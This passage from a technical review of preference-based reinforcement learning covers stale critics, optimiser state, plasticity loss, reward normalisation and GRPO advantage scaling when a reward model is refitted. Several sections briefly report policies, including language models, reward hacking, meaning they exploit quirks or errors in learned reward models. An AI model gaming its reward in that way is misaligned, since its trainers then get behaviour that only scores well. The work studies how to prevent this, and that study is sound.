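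The B-Pref benchmark comes closer to a controlled comparison of PPO and SAC. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of exploration phase and the same rule for choosing clips, and tuned each method's settings for every task. PEBBLE, which uses SAC with rescoring, beat the PPO version in most environments, with particularly large gains on robotic manipulation. Both often did poorly when even 10% of the simulated teacher's labels were wrong.

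But SAC usually needs less experience than PPO even with a fixed reward, so its lead doesn't mean that it copes better with change. The PPO version also had no entropy bonus, unlike the TRPO runs of 2017, while SAC rewards randomness by design. Adding one might have narrowed the gap, but nobody tested this in the benchmark.

On-policy learning is a simple way to keep old scores out of training, but rescoring stored experience also works and makes better use of it. In the PEBBLE experiments, a person taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas the same task took about 900 in 2017. Some of the reduction may come from PEBBLE's exploration phase.

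### The critic

Rescoring updates $r_t$ in the critic's target but leaves $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ unchanged, and that term still estimates the sum of future rewards under the old model. A2C, TRPO and PPO have the same problem because they discard old experience but keep the critic from one batch to the next. The harm depends on how the reward has changed and can be worked out from the formulas alone.

Suppose first that a refit adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct value of every state rises by

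$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{c}{1-0.99} = 100c$$

A2C computes its advantage from five rewards and two predictions:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^4 r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}) - V(s_t)$$

With a correct critic, the change in the last two terms cancels the change in the rewards. With the old critic those terms stay the same and the five rewards add about $4.9c$. (Actions later in each batch of five steps have fewer rewards in their sums, so for them the shift is smaller, down to $c$ for the last.)

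Every action now looks better than it is, but by the same amount, so the policy gradient gets noisier but keeps its average direction. The noise can be considerable. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.05, and a shift of that size moves the advantage by 0.25, about twice the typical variation in a sum of five independent rewards. Normalising rewards to zero mean removes most such shifts before they reach the critic.

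The critic corrects a constant shift slowly because its targets contain its own old predictions. Each complete fit to the five-step returns removes 4.9% of the error, so halving it takes 14 complete fits. SAC corrects the shift even more slowly. In PEBBLE, the delayed copy of the critic moved 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at every second gradient step. Even if the critic fitted its targets perfectly, halving a constant error would take about 28,000 gradient steps. At one gradient step per time step, that is longer than the 20,000 time steps between reward model refits. The error doesn't affect SAC's choice of actions as long as it is the same for every action.

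A change in the reward for one particular event is more serious. Suppose a robot's action leads to a fall 20 steps later, and new judgements lower the reward for falling by $d$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action's estimated return should fall by $0.99^{20}d$, or about $0.82d$, relative to an action that avoids the fall. A2C sums only the next five rewards, none of which has changed, and takes the rest of its estimate from the old critic. The policy update therefore doesn't reflect the new judgements and may keep making the action more likely.

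This error is a bias, so a larger batch would not average it away. The critic has to learn the new reward and propagate it to earlier states. After one complete fit, the states up to five steps before the fall have roughly the right value. After a second, the correction reaches ten steps back, and the action 20 steps before the fall gets the right advantage only after four fits. In practice the delay is longer, because a critic takes many small gradient steps and never fits its targets completely.

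Generalised advantage estimation, which Christiano and colleagues used with TRPO, passes some of the change on at once. Its formula weights the critic's error $l$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. A change in reward $k$ steps ahead should count with weight $\gamma^k$, so the share that arrives before the critic relearns is $\lambda^k$:

| Steps until the changed reward | A2C, five-step sum | $\lambda = 0.97$ (TRPO, 2017) | $\lambda = 0.92$ (PPO in PEBBLE and most of B-Pref) |
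|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 100% | 89% | 72% |
| 20 | 0% | 54% | 19% |
| 50 | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% | 0% |

A higher $\lambda$ therefore gives less bias after a refit, but more noise. A constant shift of $c$ in the reward moves the advantage by $c/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which is about $29c$ with the 2017 TRPO settings and $11c$ with $\lambda = 0.92$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\lambda = 1$ the old critic serves only as a baseline, so it can't bias the gradient. $\lambda$ is usually set below 1 to reduce noise, but a frequently changing reward is a reason to set it somewhat higher than otherwise. SAC is at the other extreme, since its targets contain only one reward and depend on the critic for everything after that.

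In language model training, the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, and $\gamma = 1$. If a refit adds $c$ to the score of every answer, the old critic's predictions don't include $c$, so it enters the temporal-difference errors only at the last token. With generalised advantage estimation, the advantage of a token that ends the answer changes by $c$, while that of a token followed by 50 more changes by $\lambda^{50}c$, or $0.08c$ at $\lambda = 0.95$. Because the change depends on the action, a rise in all scores favours short answers and a fall favours long ones until the critic has adapted to the new scores, even though the reward model's preferences about length have not changed.

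GRPO has no critic to go stale when the reward model is updated, and the new reward model's scores affect the next policy update. Its group normalisation cancels a constant shift in reward, provided that the same reward model scores the whole group. The drawback is that every token in an answer shares one advantage, so GRPO can't assign credit to the specific parts that earned the reward.

Another option is to give the critic an input that identifies the current reward. *Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) does this for a simulated four-legged robot learning from recorded data. A separate encoder network, trained beforehand on many reward functions, compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short code, which the critic and the policy receive as an extra input. When the reward changes, so does the code, and the critic can change its predictions without overwriting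 the old ones. The rewards in that work changed because the algorithm kept adjusting the balance between imitating an expert and finding diverse behaviour. A refitted preference model is a harder case because the encoder would need to have been trained on similar changes.

Engineers can also discard the critic when the reward changes completely. PEBBLE's pseudocode keeps the buffer and the policy from the exploration phase but starts the main phase with a new critic. Discarding the critic after an ordinary refit would probably be wasteful because most of what it has learned still applies.

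### The optimiser

Even after the rewards and the critic are up to date, the optimiser's state still reflects gradients from the old reward. Adam, which most of these experiments use, sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, which Ibarz and colleagues also used, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000.

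Gradients often grow after the reward model is refit because the critic's predictions are suddenly wrong. If they become ten times larger and keep the same sign, Adam's average of the gradients adjusts almost immediately, but its average of the squared gradients lags. The steps therefore grow to about five times their normal size within 20 updates and are still three times too large after 100. If the gradients become ten times smaller, the steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size and remain below a fifth for more than 1,000 updates.

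Real gradients are noisier than those in this calculation, and the constant that Adam adds to the denominator reduces the effect when gradients are very small. Still, the calculation suggests that clearing both of Adam's running averages, or lowering the learning rate for a while, is a simple precaution after a refit that changes the scores a lot. This is only arithmetic, so any benefit in preference learning would need to be tested by experiment.

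### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) demonstrates this with the Atari game Up n Down. The experimenters trained an agent for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected states and measured the returns that followed, which gave them a sequence of prediction tasks much like those a critic faces during training. A network that learned these tasks in order became less able to fit the later ones. The game's reward was fixed, so the targets changed only because the policy did. Refitting the reward model would add a second source of change.

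*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms of plasticity loss from earlier work: units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar to one another. These don't always occur together, and *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of the loss is still unknown.

Most of the damage seems to happen at the start of training. According to the survey, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found that 100 initial steps of excessive updates made a SAC agent overfit to its first experiences and hurt its performance for hundreds of thousands of steps. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studied control from camera images, traced most of the inefficiency to the critic and found that early losses of plasticity became irrecoverable. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity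 Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the largest losses came very early, and that noise in the observations made them worse.

In preference learning, the first reward models are the least accurate. Training a critic heavily on their scores may cause it lasting damage, even if later refits correct every score and none of the old ones remain in the buffer. That possibility is another reason to train the reward model before the policy begins to learn, as the 2017 team did for Atari with 500 comparisons. But none of these experiments involved refitting a reward model to new preferences, so the size of this effect is unknown.

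*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that networks trained with on-policy methods also become less able to learn, and that some remedies that had worked in supervised or off-policy learning failed. Discarding old experience therefore protects a method from stale rewards but does not necessarily keep its networks able to learn.

Researchers disagree about how much plasticity loss matters in practice. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) suggests that it may not limit performance in many small benchmark environments, but that it will matter more as tasks become more complex. The survey reports that standard networks tested by Dohare and colleagues (2024) lost all plasticity within a few million gradient steps. However, those networks learned long sequences of separate tasks, and switching tasks is probably a more drastic change than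 repeatedly refitting a reward model on overlapping comparisons.

The evidence for language models is recent and mixed. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger models lose plasticity later but still lose it, with diminishing returns to size. It also found signs of plasticity loss when the mix of training text stayed the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found that too much supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, leaves a model overconfident about the next token and hard to improve with reinforcement learning. In that study the training method changed rather than the reward, but a policy that has become overconfident under one reward model might well respond slowly to the next.

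In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The experiment compared copies of one model that differed only in whether their rewards depended on their answers. The copies whose answers affected their rewards later learned a new task faster, while the others learned about as fast as copies with no reinforcement learning. Reward training therefore does not always reduce a network's ability to learn, at least over one change of task. The experiment did not include repeated refits.

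Remedies for lost plasticity are of two kinds. Regularisation limits or perturbs the weights, and resets give part or all of the network new starting values. Resets suit off-policy methods because the new network can relearn from the replay buffer, if the stored rewards are current. An on-policy method has no buffer, so resetting the policy would lose most of what it had learned, although resetting only the critic would do less damage. For a language model, a full reset would also destroy the original training. Liu and colleagues instead use Rejuvenation, which restores plasticity while keeping the useful behaviour from fine-tuning. It improved later reinforcement learning on mathematics and agent tasks.

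Resets may also become less necessary over time. In the work on noisy observations, the loss of plasticity was smaller after each successive reset, and with resets alone it eventually became negligible. Resetting often early and rarely later would also concentrate the resets in the period when the reward model changes most.

Reusing weights between the policy and the reward model is a separate risk. Both models have to learn to interpret the screen, so Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between them, and also tried copying weights from the policy to the reward model. Training became unstable in both cases.

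### How far the scores move at each refit

All these effects are smaller if refits change the scores less. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured these changes in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. On two simulated walking tasks with ten random seeds, they recorded the reward that each successive model gave to every transition in the buffer, then calculated the variance across refits.

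The REED paper compares PEBBLE's ordinary reward model with one trained using REED, in which the reward network also learns to predict an internal representation of the next state from the current state and action. This prediction task needs no labels, so the network can train on everything in the buffer, not just the few clips that a teacher has compared. A final linear layer turns the shared features into a reward.

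With few labels, REED's rewards varied less from one refit to the next than ordinary PEBBLE's, but with 500 or more the difference was small. REED's advantage in policy performance also shrank with more labels. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, ordinary PEBBLE reached 21% of the performance achieved with the true reward, while the two versions of REED reached 62–66%. With 500 labels, PEBBLE reached 74% and REED reached 86–90%.

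Stable rewards did not necessarily cause the better performance, because low variance is not good in itself. A reward model that was never updated on new comparisons would have no variance at all. The variance also combines the effects of drift, new judgements and refit noise, and only a reduction in drift or refit noise is a clear benefit.

Metcalf and colleagues therefore froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. REED's reward models still gave better results, even though they were no longer changing. At least part of the improvement must come from more accurate rewards, so Metcalf and colleagues describe stability as only a partial explanation.

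The same test gives a rough idea of how much staleness hurts performance overall. A new policy trained on a frozen reward model has no stale critic and no network degraded by training on earlier targets, so it should do better than the original if these problems are severe. On Walker-walk it usually did slightly worse. Ibarz and colleagues likewise found no Atari game where a frozen reward model gave significantly better results than joint training, though in three games the new policy exploited errors in the frozen model, which could hide a benefit. But on Quadruped-walk, new policies trained on REED's frozen rewards did better than the original ones when there were more than 200 labels. Staleness may have held back the original policies, or the new ones may have benefited from having the final reward model from the first step.

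## What does normalising the reward do, and what can it break?

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores and only loosely determine their spread, so both can shift each time the model is refitted. Normalising the scores removes most of that shift before it reaches the policy. But it can also change the task, amplify noise, or make the reward change even when the reward model is frozen. Which of these happens depends largely on the data used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

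### Why the zero point and the scale are arbitrary

Suppose a refit adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. Two clips have $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps, and their total rewards were $R_1$ and $R_2$. The Bradley-Terry formula now gives

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1 + n_1 c}}{e^{R_1 + n_1 c} + e^{R_2 + n_2 c}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(R_1 - R_2) + (n_1 - n_2)c]}}$$

If the clips are equally long, $c$ cancels. Ibarz and colleagues used 25-step clips, so their comparisons could not constrain $c$. With clips of 30 and 25 steps, a $c$ of 0.2 would change the difference in their total rewards by 1, so the data would constrain $c$. A language model's answer usually gets one score for the whole text, and $c$ then cancels regardless of length.

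Doubling every score does change the predictions, so the comparisons constrain the scale, but only through an assumption about noise. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to supposing that a person perceives the true gap $\Delta$ plus random noise from a logistic distribution of width $s$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/s}}$$

The prediction depends only on the ratio $\Delta/s$, and the usual formula sets $s = 1$. One point of reward is therefore one unit of judgement noise, so if the labellers become more careful, the same underlying preferences produce wider reward gaps.

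The allowance for labelling mistakes has a similar effect. If people choose the better of two clips 88% of the time, the plain formula fits a gap of 1.99. Assuming that 10% of answers are random, as the Atari teams did, replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$, and the best-fitting gap becomes 2.47. At 73% agreement the gap grows only from 0.99 to 1.13, so the allowance stretches large gaps more than small ones. At 95% agreement or above, no finite gap fits best, and only regularisation stops the scores from spreading. Error-free synthetic labels always agree, so this happens for every pair that isn't a tie.

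The strength of regularisation can also change a lot. In the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, the strength of the penalty on the network's weights could change by 0.1% per training step, and each refit took 6,250 steps, so it could in principle change by a factor of about 500 within one refit. They also penalised the square of the predicted reward, which pulls the average towards zero and limits the spread. The spread at any moment therefore depends on these settings and on how long the model has trained, as well as on what people prefer.

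### What a change of scale does to each method

Suppose a refit multiplies every reward by $k$ and the critic has already adapted. With $J$ for the expected return and $\beta H$ for the entropy bonus, the policy's objective becomes

$$kJ + \beta H = k\left(J + \frac{\beta}{k} H\right)$$

Multiplying the reward by $k$ has the same effect as dividing the entropy coefficient by $k$ and multiplying the gradient by $k$. If the scores double, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 has the same weight relative to the reward as 0.005 had before.

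A TRPO step without an entropy bonus is immune. With $g$ for the policy gradient and $F$ for the matrix that measures how quickly KL divergence grows as the parameters move, the step is

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

Replacing $g$ with $kg$ multiplies both the denominator and the last factor by $k$, so the step doesn't change. TRPO then shortens the step if it breaks the KL limit or fails to improve the objective, and neither check depends on $k$. But Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus to TRPO because the reward was changing. The gradient is then $kg + \beta h$, where $h$ is the gradient of the entropy, and $k$ no longer factors out. The bonus therefore made the method sensitive to the reward's scale, which also shifts as the reward changes, so normalisation had to control it.

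A2C has no such cancellation. With plain gradient descent, its steps become $k$ times as long, although an optimiser that divides by the recent size of the gradients restores their length after a delay. The critic's squared error grows by a factor of $k^2$. A2C's policy and critic usually share most of their layers, so the critic accounts for a larger part of each update. For example, raising the reward's standard deviation from 0.05 to 1 multiplies the policy term by 20 and the critic's loss by 400.

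| Method | Effect of multiplying every reward by $k$ |
|---|---|
| A2C | Entropy coefficient acts like $\beta/k$; plain gradient steps are $k$ times as long; critic loss grows by $k^2$ |
| TRPO without an entropy bonus | None on the policy step |
| TRPO with an entropy bonus | The bonus has $1/k$ of its former weight |
| PPO with normalised advantages | None on the policy update, except that a KL penalty inside the reward has $1/k$ of its weight; critic loss grows by $k^2$ |
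| GRPO | None on the advantages |

Off-policy methods can also have constants measured in units of reward. When Ibarz and colleagues trained DQN on demonstrations as well as preferences, they added a loss that pushed the value of the expert's action at least 1 above the others. Doubling the rewards would halve that margin relative to the rewards. They normalised rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05, which they found by experiment, and describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to reward scale. They hoped that learning the whole distribution of returns instead of the average would make scale matter less, but could not get that version to train stably.

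### Where the mean and the standard deviation come from

| Scheme | Data for the statistics | Subtracts a mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation buffer | Clips that people have compared | Yes |
| Running standard deviation of returns | The policy's recent play | No |
| PopArt | The critic's recent targets | Yes |
| Batch whitening | Advantages in one batch | Yes |
| GRPO | Answers to one prompt | Yes |

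Every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues normalised the reward model's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the annotation buffer, which holds every labelled clip. The normalisation therefore changed only when the reward model was refitted. By the end, the buffer covered up to 340,000 steps of play. Their labelling schedule works out at about 50 new pairs per interval early on and about 5 near the end, so late changes in the statistics came almost entirely from the refit, which is what normalisation is supposed to correct for. But the buffer holds clips of past behaviour, so a policy that has since improved can earn rewards that average well above zero.

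*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a different kind of learned reward. Agents earned reward for reaching states that a network predicted badly, and the reward changed during training because the network kept learning. The study divided each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return, without subtracting a mean. Using the return makes sense because the critic has to predict it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return's standard deviation is about 7 times that of a single reward if rewards at different steps are independent, and 100 times if they are perfectly correlated. Dividing by the standard deviation of single rewards would therefore leave the critic's targets with a standard deviation anywhere in that range. But a curiosity reward tends to fade as the predictions improve, so the method's success here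 is better evidence about changing scale than about changing preferences.

Normalising the critic's targets raises a further problem, because changing the statistics changes the meaning of everything the critic has learned. PopArt, from van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Values Across Many Orders of Magnitude*, corrects for this. The critic computes $V(s) = \sigma\,(w^\top h(s) + b) + \mu$, where $h(s)$ is its last hidden layer. When the statistics move from $\mu, \sigma$ to $\mu', \sigma'$, PopArt sets

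$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

and every prediction $V(s)$ stays exactly as it was.

Preserving the critic's old predictions is right when the reward is fixed and the policy is finding larger returns, but it is less suitable when the reward model drifts. If a refit doubles every score, the correct values double, and so do $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A critic that left $w$ and $b$ alone would immediately double its predictions, as it should, while PopArt preserves the old values and the critic has to learn the new ones. PopArt is more helpful when new judgements change the reward for a few events, since it protects predictions about everything else. An engineer who has measured the drift on a fixed set of clips could apply the measured change to the critic directly and use PopArt for the rest. This follows from the formulas but still needs to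 be tested.

Batch whitening standardises the advantages, not the reward, using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says these statistics are noisy when computed on small minibatches, and gives this as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches. For independent, normally distributed values, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 2% with 1,024 samples, 9% with 64 and 26% with 8.

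GRPO's group statistics are noisy because they often come from only 8 or 16 answers, but subtracting the group's mean cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Subtracting one mean for the whole batch leaves these constants in the advantages. One version of REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method without a critic, combines the two approaches by subtracting the group's mean and then dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

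### When centring changes the task

Subtracting a constant from the advantages doesn't change the policy gradient on average, because the constant acts as a baseline. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can change which policy is best if the policy can influence how long an episode lasts.

A constant offset in the reward carries no information about preferences, but it can decide what the policy learns when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot earns 1.2 per step for walking well, 0.8 for limping, and nothing after it falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, limping forever has a return of 80 and falling immediately has a return of 0. If the average reward is 1 and the normaliser subtracts it, the return for limping drops to −20, so a robot that can only limp does better by falling immediately. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the exit, centring instead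 raises the reward to zero, and the policy gains nothing by reaching the exit sooner. Burda and colleagues pointed out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout.

Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, removed the early episode endings that gave clues about the task. This also made it safe to centre the reward, because adding a constant to the reward then changes the value of every state by the same amount. But it caused a problem in the submarine game Seaquest, where a small penalty replaced the end of the game. The DQN policy gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than it lost to the penalty, so it never learned to surface for air. It scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm with the true reward.

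Dividing by a standard deviation without subtracting a mean avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use the curiosity scheme when episodes vary in length. Most language-model training also avoids it, because each answer gets one score regardless of its length.

### When the spread is tiny

Suppose the reward model gives four answers to one prompt scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Their standard deviation is 0.007, and GRPO's advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0, 5, 5 and 10 would give the same advantages. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.02 means that people would prefer the best answer to the worst only 50.5% of the time. Noise from refitting the reward model, of the size that Banerjee and colleagues measured, would be far larger than that gap.

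*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The higher-scoring answer always gets +1 and the other −1.

When a group's standard deviation approaches zero, the advantage stays bounded because the differences in the numerator shrink too. In a group of $G$ answers it cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.7 for four answers and 2.6 for eight, so Hu and colleagues are not quite right to say that it explodes. The problem is that a group whose reward differences carry no useful information produces an update as large as any other. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves a lower bound on the gradient's error that grows as one over the variance of the rewards. If the noise stays the same, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples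 the bound.

Normalisation can magnify tiny reward differences between samples, especially in image generators, whose samples for one prompt often look alike. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking, because the policy optimises differences that reflect only the reward model's quirks. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests dropping prompts whose rewards vary little, using more discriminating reward models or adjusting the division by the standard deviation.

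A minor reward can dominate in the same way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that get a small bonus on top of the reward for finishing a task. When every attempt in a group fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, so nearly all the variation can come from the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales this variation up to the usual size. Lowering the bonus's coefficient doesn't help, because the division cancels it out.

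### When the normaliser moves

A running normaliser changes the reward over time even when the reward model is frozen. Suppose the policy's answers score 1 on average at first and 3 later, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. An answer that scores 2 earns +1 early in training and −1 later. This does no harm if the normaliser only supplies a baseline for the current batch. But a critic that persists between batches has to adjust to the change, and normalised rewards in a replay buffer become out of date. Storing raw scores and normalising them when the algorithm draws a batch keeps the replayed rewards up to date.

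A policy's scores also become more alike as it settles on a few good behaviours. If their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.25, dividing by it multiplies the rewards by 4. This cuts the weight of an entropy bonus relative to the reward to a quarter, while the policy is already becoming less varied.

When the reward model changes only at refits, it therefore seems better to compute the normalisation statistics once after each refit, on a fixed set of behaviour, and keep them until the next refit. Using the annotation buffer comes close to this.

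None of these schemes can repair a changed ranking. Normalising the four columns of the news-summary example as GRPO would, with the three summaries as a group, gives these advantages:

| Behaviour | Old model | Drift | New judgements | Refit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | −0.27 | −0.27 | 1.01 | −0.96 |
| Long and accurate | −1.07 | −1.07 | 0.35 | −0.42 |
| Fluent, with an invented fact | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.36 | 1.38 |

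Drift disappears completely, but the new judgements and the noise both come through, because rescaling never changes the order of the scores.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A nonlinear transformation can do something that rescaling can't, which is to reduce the incentive to push a score ever higher. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations using PPO and a frozen reward model. Their own proposal, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the policy's answer with reference answers that the initial model wrote for the same prompt:

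$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}}^m)}}$$

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises most steeply where the two answers score equally. When the new answer scores 2 points higher, the slope is 42% of its maximum, and at 6 points higher it is 1%.

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on a dataset of about 33,000 comparisons, with a reward model that was right about 70% of the time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results against the initial model, with a correction for length:

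| Reward given to PPO | Win rate after one pass | Win rate at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation either side of the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Scaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

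Ordinary normalisation gave no protection. Clipping also failed, probably because its limits followed the running mean and so rose whenever the policy raised its scores. PAR's reference answers, by contrast, stay fixed. Penalising large scores during reward-model training also ended in collapse, so training the reward model to give smaller scores wasn't enough.

Every method reached about 70% at some point (right-hand column), so reshaping the reward preserved a good policy but did not produce a better one. Stopping the raw-score run at the right moment would have done as well, but choosing that moment requires a trustworthy judge outside the reward model. PAR's lead over min-max scaling was about 4 points, slightly less than the 5 claimed in the paper's abstract.

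PAR needed only one reference answer per prompt, and it kept working over two passes through the data, while min-max scaling failed. But PAR showed signs of reward hacking late in training with Llama3-8B on a second dataset. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the sigmoid flattening near its upper limit.

PAR's behaviour under refits is partly predictable. The new reward model would have to rescore the reference answers. Any offset in its scores would then cancel, even one that differs between prompts, but a change of scale would not. If a refit doubled all the gaps, an answer that had led the reference answers by 2 points would lead by 4, and the incentive to improve it further would fall to about a third of what it was. PAR therefore needs a reward model whose predicted probabilities stay accurate from one refit to the next.

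### Should GRPO divide by the group's standard deviation?

The argument over dividing by the group's standard deviation began with rewards that came from a program rather than a learned model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They objected that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where nearly all the answers get the same reward. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and also the division by each answer's length. It made wrong answers much shorter, but the experiment doesn't show what dropping the standard deviation contributed, because they removed both divisions together. Dropping the length division is the more obvious explanation.

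Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the effect exactly for such 0/1 rewards. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, GRPO's update has size proportional to

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and Dr. GRPO's is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Both learn most from an even split and nothing from a unanimous group. With eight answers, a question that the policy solves once gets 66% of the largest possible update under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. In effect, Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rewards progress at the extremes more. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raised the share of the gradient from extreme questions from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether that is a bias or a sensible preference for hard questions depends on what the engineers want.

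In practice, the choice has made little difference with this kind of reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all on an 8-billion-parameter model. All three performed similarly, with the batch version marginally ahead. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference. However, *Part I* (2025), a study of common tricks in training for reasoning, found a clear advantage in subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

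These results may not carry over to learned rewards, because marks of 0 and 1 are either identical or far apart. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case the group drops out, or at least 0.33. A learned reward model can produce a standard deviation of any size, including the 0.007 in the earlier example.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested both cases. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score on a second benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. With 0/1 rewards in mathematics, removing it had little effect. The paper explains this by treating each score as a true value plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation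 of 0.05, only 20% of the variance in the group's scores comes from real differences, compared with 99% if they have a standard deviation of 1. Group normalisation gives both groups the same variance, whereas centring alone leaves the first with about an eightieth of the second's. The comparison didn't vary the reward model, so it doesn't measure the noise that refits add.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also pushes a model towards overconfident predictions when it has to state the probability of a chance event, according to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Without the division, the advantages are approximately unbiased.

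Hu and colleagues also used a learned reward model, trained on about 700,000 comparisons and then frozen. REINFORCE++ with one answer per prompt and batch-wide normalisation scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, and GRPO with four answers per prompt scored 46.8. GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy both rose faster, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking. This is weak evidence, because the final scores were practically equal and the group sizes differed. Fu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their frozen reward model. In their GRPO runs the win rate eventually fell, but the reward model's score fell too, so they saw no hacking and credited the group normalisation for this.

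REINFORCE++ did better than GRPO on some mathematics tests with rule-based rewards. After training on only 30 competition questions, an extreme case, GRPO solved 95% of them and none of the next year's on a single attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training questions and 2.5% of the next year's. With ordinary training sets, the differences were about one or two points, and GRPO was ahead on one of three tests.

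Normalising with batch statistics also requires subtracting the group's mean. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), normalising over the batch alone had almost no training effect, because differences in difficulty between queries outweighed the differences between answers. Group normalisation did better but still added too much noise. Centring within the group and then rescaling in a separate step worked best.

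None of these experiments compared the schemes while refitting a reward model. Without the division, a refit that doubles the scores would also double the advantages, a drawback that hardly matters with 0/1 marks. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation looks like the best choice in theory, because it removes each prompt's offset and any overall change of scale. If the batch has a standard deviation of 1, the four nearly equal answers get advantages of about 0.01 instead of 1.4.

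## Why does a changing reward call for an entropy bonus?

Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus to TRPO because its trust region might leave too little exploration when the reward changes. A trust region slows a policy's loss of randomness. With a fixed reward that is often enough, because the policy has time to try the alternatives before it settles on one. But a trust region doesn't restore randomness, and after many small updates the policy can be nearly deterministic. If refitting the reward model then changes the scores, the policy has to relearn actions it has almost stopped taking.

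### A reversal between two actions

Suppose there are two actions and the better one earns $D$ more than the other. With an entropy bonus of coefficient $b$, a policy that picks the better action with probability $p$ maximises

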